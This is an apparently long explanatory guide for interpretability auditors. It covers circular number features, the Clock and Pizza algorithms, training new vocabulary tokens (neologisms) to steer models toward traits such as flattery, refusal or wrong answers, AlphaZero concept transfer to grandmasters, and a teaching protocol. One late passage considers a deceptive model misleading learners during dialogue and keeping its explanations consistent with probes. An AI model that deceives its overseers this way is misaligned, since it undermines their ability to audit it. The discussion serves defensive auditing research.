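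This result is compatible with the weekday experiments. Moving a point to another day's angle produced the matching answer, which shows that the model gets the day from the point's position on the circle. The experiments don't show that the model adds by rotating the point, so an auditor should claim only what the intervention tested.

The circle may come from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so a table of these rates stays the same if every month moves forward by one. The basic patterns in such a table are waves, and a sine and a cosine of the same frequency make a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those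 of musical chords. An auditor can use these results to guess a feature's form from the training text, but a model that learned the text well would have the circle whether or not it ever used the circle to calculate.

### Two algorithms on the same circle

Even when a network does use a circle, the same circle can serve different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small network to add numbers modulo 59, and both placed the numbers on circles. One kind added the angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' account, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the two points and worked out the answer from the direction of the midpoint, which they call the Pizza algorithm. The scores that the two algorithms give an answer $c$ are

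$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On an ordinary clock face, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The Clock algorithm gives the answer 8 a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm also gives 8 a score of 1 for 4 + 4, but for 1 + 7 it gives every answer a score of 0. This is because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the center, which has no direction.

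When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Pizza formula explained 99 percent. An auditor who had not thought of the Pizza algorithm might have accepted the Clock formula. The network solved only 33 percent of the problems with one circle but 91 percent with three, because points that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

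*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one abstract algorithm, which approximately recovers a number from its remainders. Either formula may be enough to support a safety claim that the network adds correctly on average. But if the claim is that the network is equally reliable for every pair of numbers, the auditor needs to know which algorithm it uses and should test the pairs for which the formulas disagree most.

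### Predictions beyond the examples

An equation that passes these tests can predict the activity for inputs that nobody has tried. The helix gives a specific activity for 63 even if the auditor left 63 out of the fit, and the auditor can insert that activity into the model and check the answer. A set of examples or a list of neighboring features can't predict activity this precisely. The equation's prediction is also easier for someone else to check because it can clearly fail.

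The prediction is only reliable within the range the auditor tested. In GPT-J, the number representations jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, apparently because the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Someone who fitted the line only up to 99 would have no warning of the jump.

The method also requires the auditor to know what to measure. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They succeeded after using the features to work out which quantities to look for. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number. An auditor who doesn't know the quantity can start with groups of similar latents, as Engels and colleagues did, and check whether the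 inputs follow a recognizable order along any shape that appears.

So far, few features are known that can be described with an equation. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents for irreducibility, and the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They did not know why they had found so few other interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, they may need more than two dimensions, or the search may have missed them. Most of the successful cases involve quantities that people already had words for, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line.

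## Coining a word for the feature

If neither an existing phrase nor an equation describes a feature, an auditor can coin a new word (a neologism) for it. People coin words such as "doomscrolling" for things they often need to mention. Researchers have also taught language models new words that produce a particular kind of response when a user includes them in a prompt. A model can respond to such a word even if nobody understands it, so the auditor has to find out separately how the word affects the model and what people can learn from it.

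### Why a new word might help

In their position paper on AI and vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding AI as a problem of communication. A word lets people refer to a concept without explaining it each time, even before they fully understand it. A useful word also has a suitable level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use again, while "thing" is too general to convey much. Similarly, a complete account of a network's calculations is too specific, and a list of its inputs and outputs is too general.

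People can also combine new words with existing ones. Suppose $\text{good}_M$ means good by a model's own standard, which matches the human standard except that it favors longer answers. A user could then ask for answers that are $\text{good}_M$ but short.

Their last argument is that a new word makes people less likely to read a human concept into the model. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

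Zhang and colleagues give an example of how easily people can miss such differences. They looked for the concept "starts with this letter" in 36 sparse autoencoders, for each of the 26 letters. The learned concept matched the human one in only 5 percent of the 936 cases. It was usually closer to "this letter is near the start", although no simple description fitted exactly, and scores on held-out data did not reveal the difference. A new word would at least not imply a match, but $\text{sentiment}_M$ still contains "sentiment", so readers may keep the old meaning and forget the subscript.

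### Objections to new words

One objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues predict instead that superhuman systems will widen the gap. They add that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, such as a meaningless change to a prompt that drastically alters the response. Neither reply is conclusive. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without using any unfamiliar concepts, and a prompt that breaks a model may exploit a flaw that is not a concept. Still, the objection matters little to an auditor, because convergence in future models would not explain a feature in the current one.

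The objection that existing words are enough is harder to dismiss. Hewitt and colleagues compare doing without a new word to defining a house every time one mentions it. This is a good argument for abbreviating a known description, but the abbreviation adds nothing to what the auditor knows. If nobody has a description, the new word is a placeholder until someone studies the feature.

Experiments that compare new words with plain English show little advantage for the new words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suitable for young schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, while plain English instructions closed 94.8 percent.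 For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2 percent of the gap and plain English instructions closed 85.7 percent.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word on 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", plausible but unsupported statements by a model. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to generate what the new word stood for reduced hallucinated answers from 28.7 to 21.9 percent, while the same instruction with the ordinary word "hallucinations" reduced them to 19.1 percent. Both instructions worked mainly by making the model decline to answer more often, so it also gave fewer correct answers.

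These results do not show that existing words are always enough, because the researchers had chosen the concepts in English. A fair test would need a concept that people had found inside a model but could not describe.

A third objection is that a complete map of a model's circuits would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such maps will not scale to large models, and that biologists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm without fully understanding how the worm works. The comparison with the worm is imperfect, because researchers can read every weight in a network and rerun it with any activation changed. Words have the same problem with scale, since nobody could learn millions of them. An auditor can use both approaches, because a map can show what one feature does and a word can make that feature easier to discuss.

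### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea in depth on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary that never appears in ordinary text, and copy its embedding from an existing word unrelated to the concept.
2. Freeze the rest of the model. It will then behave exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.
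3. Collect training pairs. Each prompt is a question followed by "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The chosen response comes from a strong language model that the researchers told to be concise, and the rejected response is Gemma's usual one.
4. Adjust the embedding step by step to make the chosen responses more likely.

Let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability that the model gives the chosen response, and $\Delta_r$ the same amount for the rejected response. Either can be negative. Training minimizes

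$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term rewards the model for favoring the chosen response over the rejected one more than it did at the start. The second rewards it for making the chosen response more likely than before. This is a shorter way to write the formula that Park and colleagues print. In the first term, Hewitt and colleagues add the model's original preference for the chosen response instead of subtracting it. That is probably a misprint, because their position paper describes the term as measuring a change from the original likelihoods.

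Before training, both terms are $\log 2$, so the loss is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.2$, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.18. If training instead lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 25, the first term is the same, but the second term raises the total to 2.18. Without the second term, training could reduce the loss by making both responses unlikely. This happened in early experiments for the position paper, and the model's text deteriorated.

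### What the words did

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts, using 700 questions with three sampled responses each (2,100 training instances), and tested it on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behavior and the training examples each word closed. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the short training examples averaged 90. With the new word, the answers averaged 54 words, so the word closed 105 percent of the gap.

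The table also shows how well a long English description and a single English synonym worked as replacements for the word. Both come from asking Gemma about the word.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
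| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Six of the seven words worked very well. The word for long text worked poorly, raising the average length from 778 words to only 1,046, while the training examples averaged 1,512. The loss function also mattered. When the researchers trained the embedding only to make the chosen responses likely, the average share of the gap closed fell from 92 to 70 percent, and the word for frequent use of "like" closed only 30 percent.

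On this model, putting ten examples in the prompt worked much less well than training a new word. The examples closed an average of 46 percent of the gap on five of the concepts, compared with about 100 percent for the trained words. With the much larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, examples alone closed 86 percent, so training may matter less for stronger models.

The words also did well on five narrower topics from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. On four of them, including references to islands and forms of the word "write", they matched or beat a prompt that described the topic in English.

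Park and colleagues compared new words with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices inside the model. A new word required training only 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for LoRA, and closed more of the gap for both concepts. However, they did not search for the best LoRA settings, and their LoRA model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

### Asking the model what the word means

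Hewitt and colleagues call a model's English account of a new word a self-verbalization. To get synonyms, they asked Gemma for a list and wrote the opening of its reply so that it would comply. For longer descriptions, they asked 12 questions, such as what kinds of responses the word refers to. Gemma's training had included only requests for answers, not descriptions of the word, but it still described the wrong-answer word's responses as "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

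A model can easily make up such an account, so the researchers tested each one with a plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether Gemma's behavior changed in the same way. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows when models can describe their learned words correctly.

The 83 percent average for long descriptions needs some caution because Gemini-2.5-Flash, not Gemma, wrote the final descriptions. It had read Gemma's replies with and without the new word, so it could also describe how those replies sounded. The researchers suspect that this happened with the "like" word, because Gemma used "like" constantly while answering questions about it. The description called for frequent use of "like" but also for a solitary, introspective tone, and it closed only 32 percent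 of the gap.

The 127 percent for wrong answers is misleading too. The training examples were factually wrong answers, but the description called for random words, random characters and misspellings. A judge that only rates how wrong an answer is will give gibberish a high score. Capping each concept's score at 100 percent would lower the average for long descriptions from 83 to 78 percent. A plug-in evaluation therefore shows that two phrases affect the measured property similarly, but the auditor still has to read the responses to see what else changed.

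### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms for the word coined for single-sentence answers. The response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. Requesting "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence, even though the synonym had looked like a failure. The response to a request for a tiramisu recipe listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by an instruction to repeat.

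The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that to people seems unrelated but has a similar effect on the model. Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" describes the new word better than the phrase the researchers had in mind.

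Asking for "a record answer" left the length almost unchanged at 42.8 sentences, so the result is not just a reaction to any odd request. It is less clear whether people would find "lack" unrelated to short answers, since someone might guess that an answer that lacks almost everything is short. Hewitt and colleagues did not ask people to guess.

### Do synonyms echo the starting word?

Some of the other synonyms may come from the word whose embedding the researchers copied at the start. Hewitt and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their appendix supports it in several cases.

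They started the "like" word from "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as its synonyms. None of these closed more than 5 percent of the gap. The flattery word also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", which could combine "single" with praise.

The short-text word started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking Gemma for an accurate answer, without any new word, closed 27 percent of the gap, compared with 36 percent for "exact". The single-sentence word also started from "accurate". In one reply about it, Gemma gave an example of what it called an "accurate" answer, although the prompt did not contain "accurate".

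Other cases do not fit this explanation. The long-text word also started from "accurate", but its synonyms were terms such as "detailed" and "lengthy". Park and colleagues started both of their words from "general". The synonyms for one included "brief" and "succinct", and those for the other included "childlike" and "simple".

An auditor can check whether the synonyms merely reflect the starting word by training the word several times from unrelated starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur. The starting word should also go through the plug-in evaluation, to show how much effect it has by itself. Until someone runs these checks, a strange synonym such as "unrivaled" for flattery is weak evidence of a concept that people lack.

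### A concept that is hard to show by example

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for "likely" responses, a concept people cannot easily recognize. A response counted as likely if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than a reference response, by a small margin. They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers containing more numbers.

When they used the new word to ask for a likely answer, 67 percent of responses qualified, compared with 28 percent when they gave five examples instead. When they asked for all three concepts at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. Examples did better when they asked only for short answers, at 92 percent compared with 74 percent for the new word.

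The word for "likely" produced likely answers 67 percent of the time, so the model seems to have learned the harder concept, but it may have learned partly to shorten its answers. The word for short answers produced likely ones even more often, 72 percent of the time. Hewitt and colleagues reply that when they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, only 4 percent of the responses were short. But only 24 percent of the responses were likely, so the word worked much less well when brevity could not help.

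The evidence on combining words is mixed. When Park and colleagues used their two words in one prompt, the score for suitability to schoolchildren fell from 69 to 23 percent. Hewitt and colleagues raised the average score for pairs of words from 52 to 76 percent by training longer and with more varied prompts. *Skill Neologisms*, a 2026 paper, trains new words to improve a model's performance on specific skills, and reports that separately trained words can work together without further training.

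### From a feature to a word

All these words start from data that illustrate a concept someone has chosen. An auditor with an unlabeled feature has a direction in activation space but no such data. Two searches of arXiv in 2026 found no paper that trained a word from a given feature, though one may have been published elsewhere. Sastre and Rosá suggest that their words may indirectly activate relevant features, but they did not train the words from those features.

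In the closest experiment, described in the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried to coin a word for the standard that Gemma 2B, an earlier small model, used when rating answers. They sampled seven answers to each instruction, had Gemma rate them from 1 to 5, and trained the word to favor the highest-rated answer over the lowest, so the word came from the model's judgments instead of a human definition. Gemma then gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers requested as "extremely $\text{good}_M$" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not $\text{good}_M$". The difference is small, and an ordinary request for an "extremely good" answer would be a useful comparison.

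There are at least three ways to start from a feature instead, all of them untested:

- **Use steering to make the training pairs.** The chosen response comes from the model with the feature raised, and the rejected one from the unmodified model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoder features steer models substantially better than AxBench had suggested, which makes this more practical. But the word would cover only what raising the feature does to the output, and would leave out what makes the feature fire.
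- **Train the word on questions about the exemplar set.** The model would see a text and answer whether the new word applies, with firing inputs as positive examples and near misses as negative ones. The word could still pick up a property that merely accompanies the firing.
- **Adjust the embedding until it activates the feature directly.** The loss would reward a typical activation on many prompts and penalize changes to other features. As with synthetic images, the resulting input might activate the feature in a way that no ordinary text does.

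In each case, the auditor should test whether the word's effect depends on the feature. Suppose a word raises the share of refusals from 10 to 70 percent on held-out prompts. If ablating the feature while the word is in the prompt reduces the share to 15 percent, nearly all of the effect depends on the feature. If the share falls only to 60 percent, most of the effect probably doesn't, though the auditor should also check whether later features are compensating for the ablation.

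### Obeying a word and understanding it

A model may follow an instruction containing a word but be unable to identify what the word applies to. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested this in a pilot on two small Qwen models. They trained some words only with requests such as "Give me a ~short answer". They then tested whether the model could identify texts that showed the concept, and whether it chose the same text from a pair when the order changed. The words failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss function.

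Words trained with direct questions about the concept passed in 17 of 18 runs. The full version of the method trains the model to name the behavior in a text, decide whether the word applies, and choose which of two texts shows more of the behavior. It also trains the model to write the word in its answers, which Hewitt and colleagues had not allowed. An auditor who wants a model to report where a concept occurs should therefore use this kind of training, then check the reports against the feature's activations.

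People have to learn the new word separately from the model. In Mistral 7B, the word is a list of 4,096 numbers that a person cannot read and that would not work in a different model. The position paper acknowledges that a word can refer to a concept before anyone understands it, and that the learner must be able to grasp the concept. Later experiments by the same authors measured how models respond to the words but did not test whether people can predict those responses. For example, someone who learned only that a new word means "lack" might expect an unhelpful answer or none, and be surprised to get a short recipe for tiramisu.

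## Teaching people a machine's concept

The fullest attempt to teach people a concept taken from inside a network is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. The researchers searched its network for concepts that human players might lack, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players. The players got examples but no names or explanations, so the study is a useful model for an auditor with a feature that nobody can label.

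### Finding a concept vector

AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, and ends with one preferred line of play and many weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, and that a direction $v$ in activation space represents that concept. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and let $z_{t,j}^-$ be the activity at the same point in a weaker line that branches off at move $j$. The method looks for

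$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^- \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimizing this sum tends to set most entries to zero, which gives a sparse vector. For a concept that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

In a three-dimensional toy example, the preferred line differs from two weaker ones by (1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 1). The formula as printed would accept a vector of zeros, so this example also requires $v$ to score the preferred line at least 1 higher than each weaker one. Both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5) meet this condition. The method chooses the first because its entries add up to 1 instead of 2.

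One position supplies only a few dozen comparisons of this kind, while a vector in the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 entries. Many different vectors can therefore fit the comparisons, and some will describe only that position.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that already have names. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the inequalities held in about 92 percent of held-out cases. Strengthening these vectors inside the network also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on the same theme, which suggests the network uses them. These tests covered only named themes, so they are only indirect evidence about the new concepts.

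### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself from late in training. They then filtered the resulting concepts twice.

The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first student improved much more, so the gain didn't come only from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, because the researchers required a student that started below the 20 percent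 limit.

Student networks trained on a concept also got better at random positions, though less than at the concept's own positions, so some of what they learned was general chess skill. The students also share their teacher's architecture and part of its training history, so a concept they learn easily may still be hard for people.

The second filter tested whether a concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and found the main directions of activity for each, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for the human ones. A concept's novelty score is

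$$\min_\beta \Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, 100 human directions account for 60 percent of its squared length, and 100 AlphaZero directions account for 70 percent. The score is then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A concept passed if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ the researchers tried. This test removed another 27.1 percent and left less than 2 percent of the original concepts.

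A positive score is weak evidence that people lack the concept, because grandmasters may know an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies. AlphaZero's games would then contain more of it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their new concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar settings.

### Linking new concepts to named ones

The researchers also built a graph relating the new concepts to named ones, much as an auditor might relate an unlabeled feature to labeled ones. They scored how strongly each concept was present in thousands of positions, then used regression to predict each concept's score from the scores of all the others. When one concept contributed significantly to predicting another, they drew a link from the first to the second.

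One new concept was linked to space (control of more of the board) and to recapturing pieces. Both links fit the example positions, in which AlphaZero gains space and later wins back material. But the full graph contains 29 percent of all possible links, and about a sixth as many would pass the 5 percent significance level even if no concepts were related. A single link is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are related. As a check, the researchers trained students on one concept, and the students improved more on concepts linked to it than on unlinked ones. This supports the graph as a whole, but the description "related to space and recapture" would still fit many chess plans.

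### Four grandmasters

The preprint thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, but neither version reveals whose scores are whose. Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, and different players got different concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The players spent two hours choosing moves in four positions per concept.
2. They spent an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the main lines from its search.
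3. They spent two hours on four new positions per concept.

The researchers randomly divided the positions between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a position illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reasons for the move.

| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
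|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here come from the counts. The published table lists a 6-point gain for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 of 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 positions before teaching and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

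In one example position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece maneuvers that span the board, but say such concepts are difficult to label "without oversimplifying them".

Another concept had a clearer effect. The player who studied it solved none of its four positions before teaching and two of four afterward. In one position, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square, because the pawn's new position made a later queen sacrifice work. In another position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The researchers concede that the connection between these examples may not be obvious.

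### What the improvement could mean

With four positions per concept in each phase, one extra correct answer raises a score by 25 percentage points. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, and the gains add up to 11 positions, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes is less favorable. If each of the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5 percent of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

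A bigger weakness is that the human study had no control. Some of the AI students trained on random positions for comparison, but every grandmaster studied the concepts on which they were later tested. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up, or because they had learned something general about AlphaZero that could help with several concepts, such as that it often prefers a quiet regrouping move to an immediate attack. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that top players do this anyway. That is a reasonable answer to priming, but the players may still have learned AlphaZero's general preferences. This is more plausible because the AI students trained on random positions also improved. Testing each player on a concept they had not studied would have helped separate these explanations.

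A player can also find AlphaZero's move without having its concept. Players found a quarter of the moves before any teaching, and a strong player can reach a good move through different reasoning. Conversely, a player might have the concept and still miss the move. After teaching, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. In one drawn position, several moves were equally good, so missing AlphaZero's choice revealed little about whether a player had learned the concept.

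The test also didn't measure whether players could tell if a concept was present in a position, a skill that matters to an auditor. Every test position was an example of a concept the player had studied, so someone who always chose the quiet regrouping move might have scored well without knowing where the concept stops applying.

Others can check only part of this work. The researchers published all the positions they used with the players, so another team could repeat the teaching and add a control. But AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are private.

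### Later experiments

No direct replication with grandmasters seems to have appeared, but several later studies cover parts of what was missing. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, included a proper control group. They asked 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. People rarely discover the best strategy, which was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points, because they avoid losses. The researchers randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five generations. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the strategy. People in later generations could watch and copy a player from the generation before, but every network was new.

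In the populations without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people in every later generation learned it, even though only the second generation could watch the machines directly. This is strong evidence that people can learn a strategy from a machine's examples and pass it on. However, the strategy, "take losses early", is easy to say, and about 30 to 50 percent of people in the later generations of these populations mentioned it in writing, so the result may not extend to a concept that is hard to put into words.

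Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, added the negative examples that the AlphaZero study lacked. They showed language models positions that followed a good move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked for a rule that told them apart. They then tested each rule on new positions of both kinds and on near misses, which shared their early moves with the good positions but had since lost the advantage. For example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positions the model had seen but also matched a near miss. They scored each rule by its lowest accuracy across the three groups. With direct prompting, eight language models averaged 3 to 17 percent. When the models instead chose from rules that the researchers had screened on 200,000 other positions, they averaged 17 to 30 percent.

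Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations based on screened rules 60 percent of the time (confidence interval 49 to 71 percent). They only stated a preference, so the study doesn't show that the explanations taught them anything. Press and Golubev also say their score does not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

It is also unclear how far a learned concept extends. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. The paper studies a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Testing the grandmasters on Chess960 positions could show whether what they learned holds beyond familiar setups, as long as AlphaZero itself plays well there.

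### Teaching by dialogue

The grandmasters could not get an explanation from AlphaZero when its moves differed from theirs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as an interactive teacher of its own concepts. The model would track what the learner seems to know and choose explanations, examples and quizzes accordingly. In the paper's hypothetical version of the chess study, a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play would get puzzles on positional play. The paper reports no experiment.

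The evaluator would score the learner on how well they predict the concept on new cases. Kim and colleagues write the concept as a function $f(x,y)$ of an input $x$ and, where relevant, an output $y$. The concept might be whether the model would refuse a request, or whether a particular neuron fires. The learner predicts $\hat{c}$, and the evaluator compares it with the true value $c = f(x,y)$. This suits an unlabeled feature because an auditor can measure the activation directly, without relying on anything the model writes.

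Dialogue makes studies harder to repeat, since each learner's questions lead to a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest developing the method with language models in place of human learners, and ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. An auditor could give a second learner the first learner's examples in the same order, but without the dialogue. If the learners who had the dialogue do better across many pairs, adapting the lesson probably helped.

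Kim and colleagues concede that their approach is a poor fit for high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive. A conversation may miss important behavior, and a deceptive model could mislead the learner. They recommend examining the model's internals directly in such cases. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question the model while they ablate or amplify parts of it. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects of these changes, and contradictions might expose it.

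This reply is untested, and contradictions would be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain their own behavior, so even an honest model might contradict the evidence. Consistency would not be very reassuring either, because a model could describe an intervention's effects correctly and leave out the one fact that matters.

Scoring learners against measured activations gives some protection, because a false lesson should produce wrong predictions, but an incomplete lesson is harder to catch. If 1 percent of a feature's firings involve something the model never mentions, a learner can still predict the other 99 percent. The auditor, not the model, should therefore choose the held-out inputs and include rare ones that are relevant to the safety claim. If deception is a serious possibility, the auditor should choose the teaching examples too.

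### A teaching protocol

An auditor can avoid the main weaknesses of the AlphaZero study by teaching two unlabeled features, A and B. The features should fire about equally often and have similar intruder scores, but be far apart in the feature graph, since learning one concept may help with related ones. Half of the readers, chosen at random, learn A, and the rest learn B. Each feature is the untaught control for the readers who learned the other.

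1. **Pretest.** All readers predict whether each feature fires on a set of new inputs, without feedback. The inputs for each feature include firing examples, near misses and random text. Before this test, readers see a few firing examples of both features, because otherwise they could only guess.
2. **Teaching.** Readers practice on one feature and learn after each answer whether it fired. Both groups should get the same amount of practice, starting with a hundred or so judgments. If the auditor has coined words for the features, both groups should get one.
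3. **Immediate test.** Readers predict both features on new inputs, again without feedback. Whoever runs the test should not know which feature each reader learned.
4. **Delayed test.** About a week later, readers repeat the test with inputs they have never seen, some of them from a different corpus. This shows whether they remember something that they can still apply, or were relying on examples fresh in their minds.

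In a hypothetical result, readers' scores rise from 55 percent at the pretest to 80 percent at the delayed test on the feature they were taught, and from 54 to 63 percent on the untaught feature. The 9-point gain on the untaught feature reflects practice with the task and anything general that readers learned about the model. The other 16 points of the 25-point gain on the taught feature come from teaching that specific feature.

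Readers should also write down a reason after each prediction. Nobody knows the correct reasoning for an unlabeled feature, so the auditor should score only the predictions. If several readers independently give the same reason, the auditor can treat it as a candidate label and test it on beginners, as in the chick-sexing study.

If readers improve no more on the taught feature than on the control, the feature may be unlearnable, or the lesson may have been too short or badly designed. The auditor can check the lesson by teaching a third feature the same way, choosing one that has a reliable label and hiding the label from readers. If readers don't learn that feature either, the auditor needs to fix the lesson before drawing conclusions about the unlabeled features.

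## Testing understanding by prediction

The teaching protocol scores readers on how well they predict a feature's firing, and the same test works for every other kind of description. An observer with an exemplar set judges whether a new input resembles the firing examples. An observer with a feature graph reasons from the labels of neighboring features, and one with an equation calculates the activation. People who have learned a coined word should be able to predict where it applies. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer can use a description to predict what the feature or the model does on held-out inputs.

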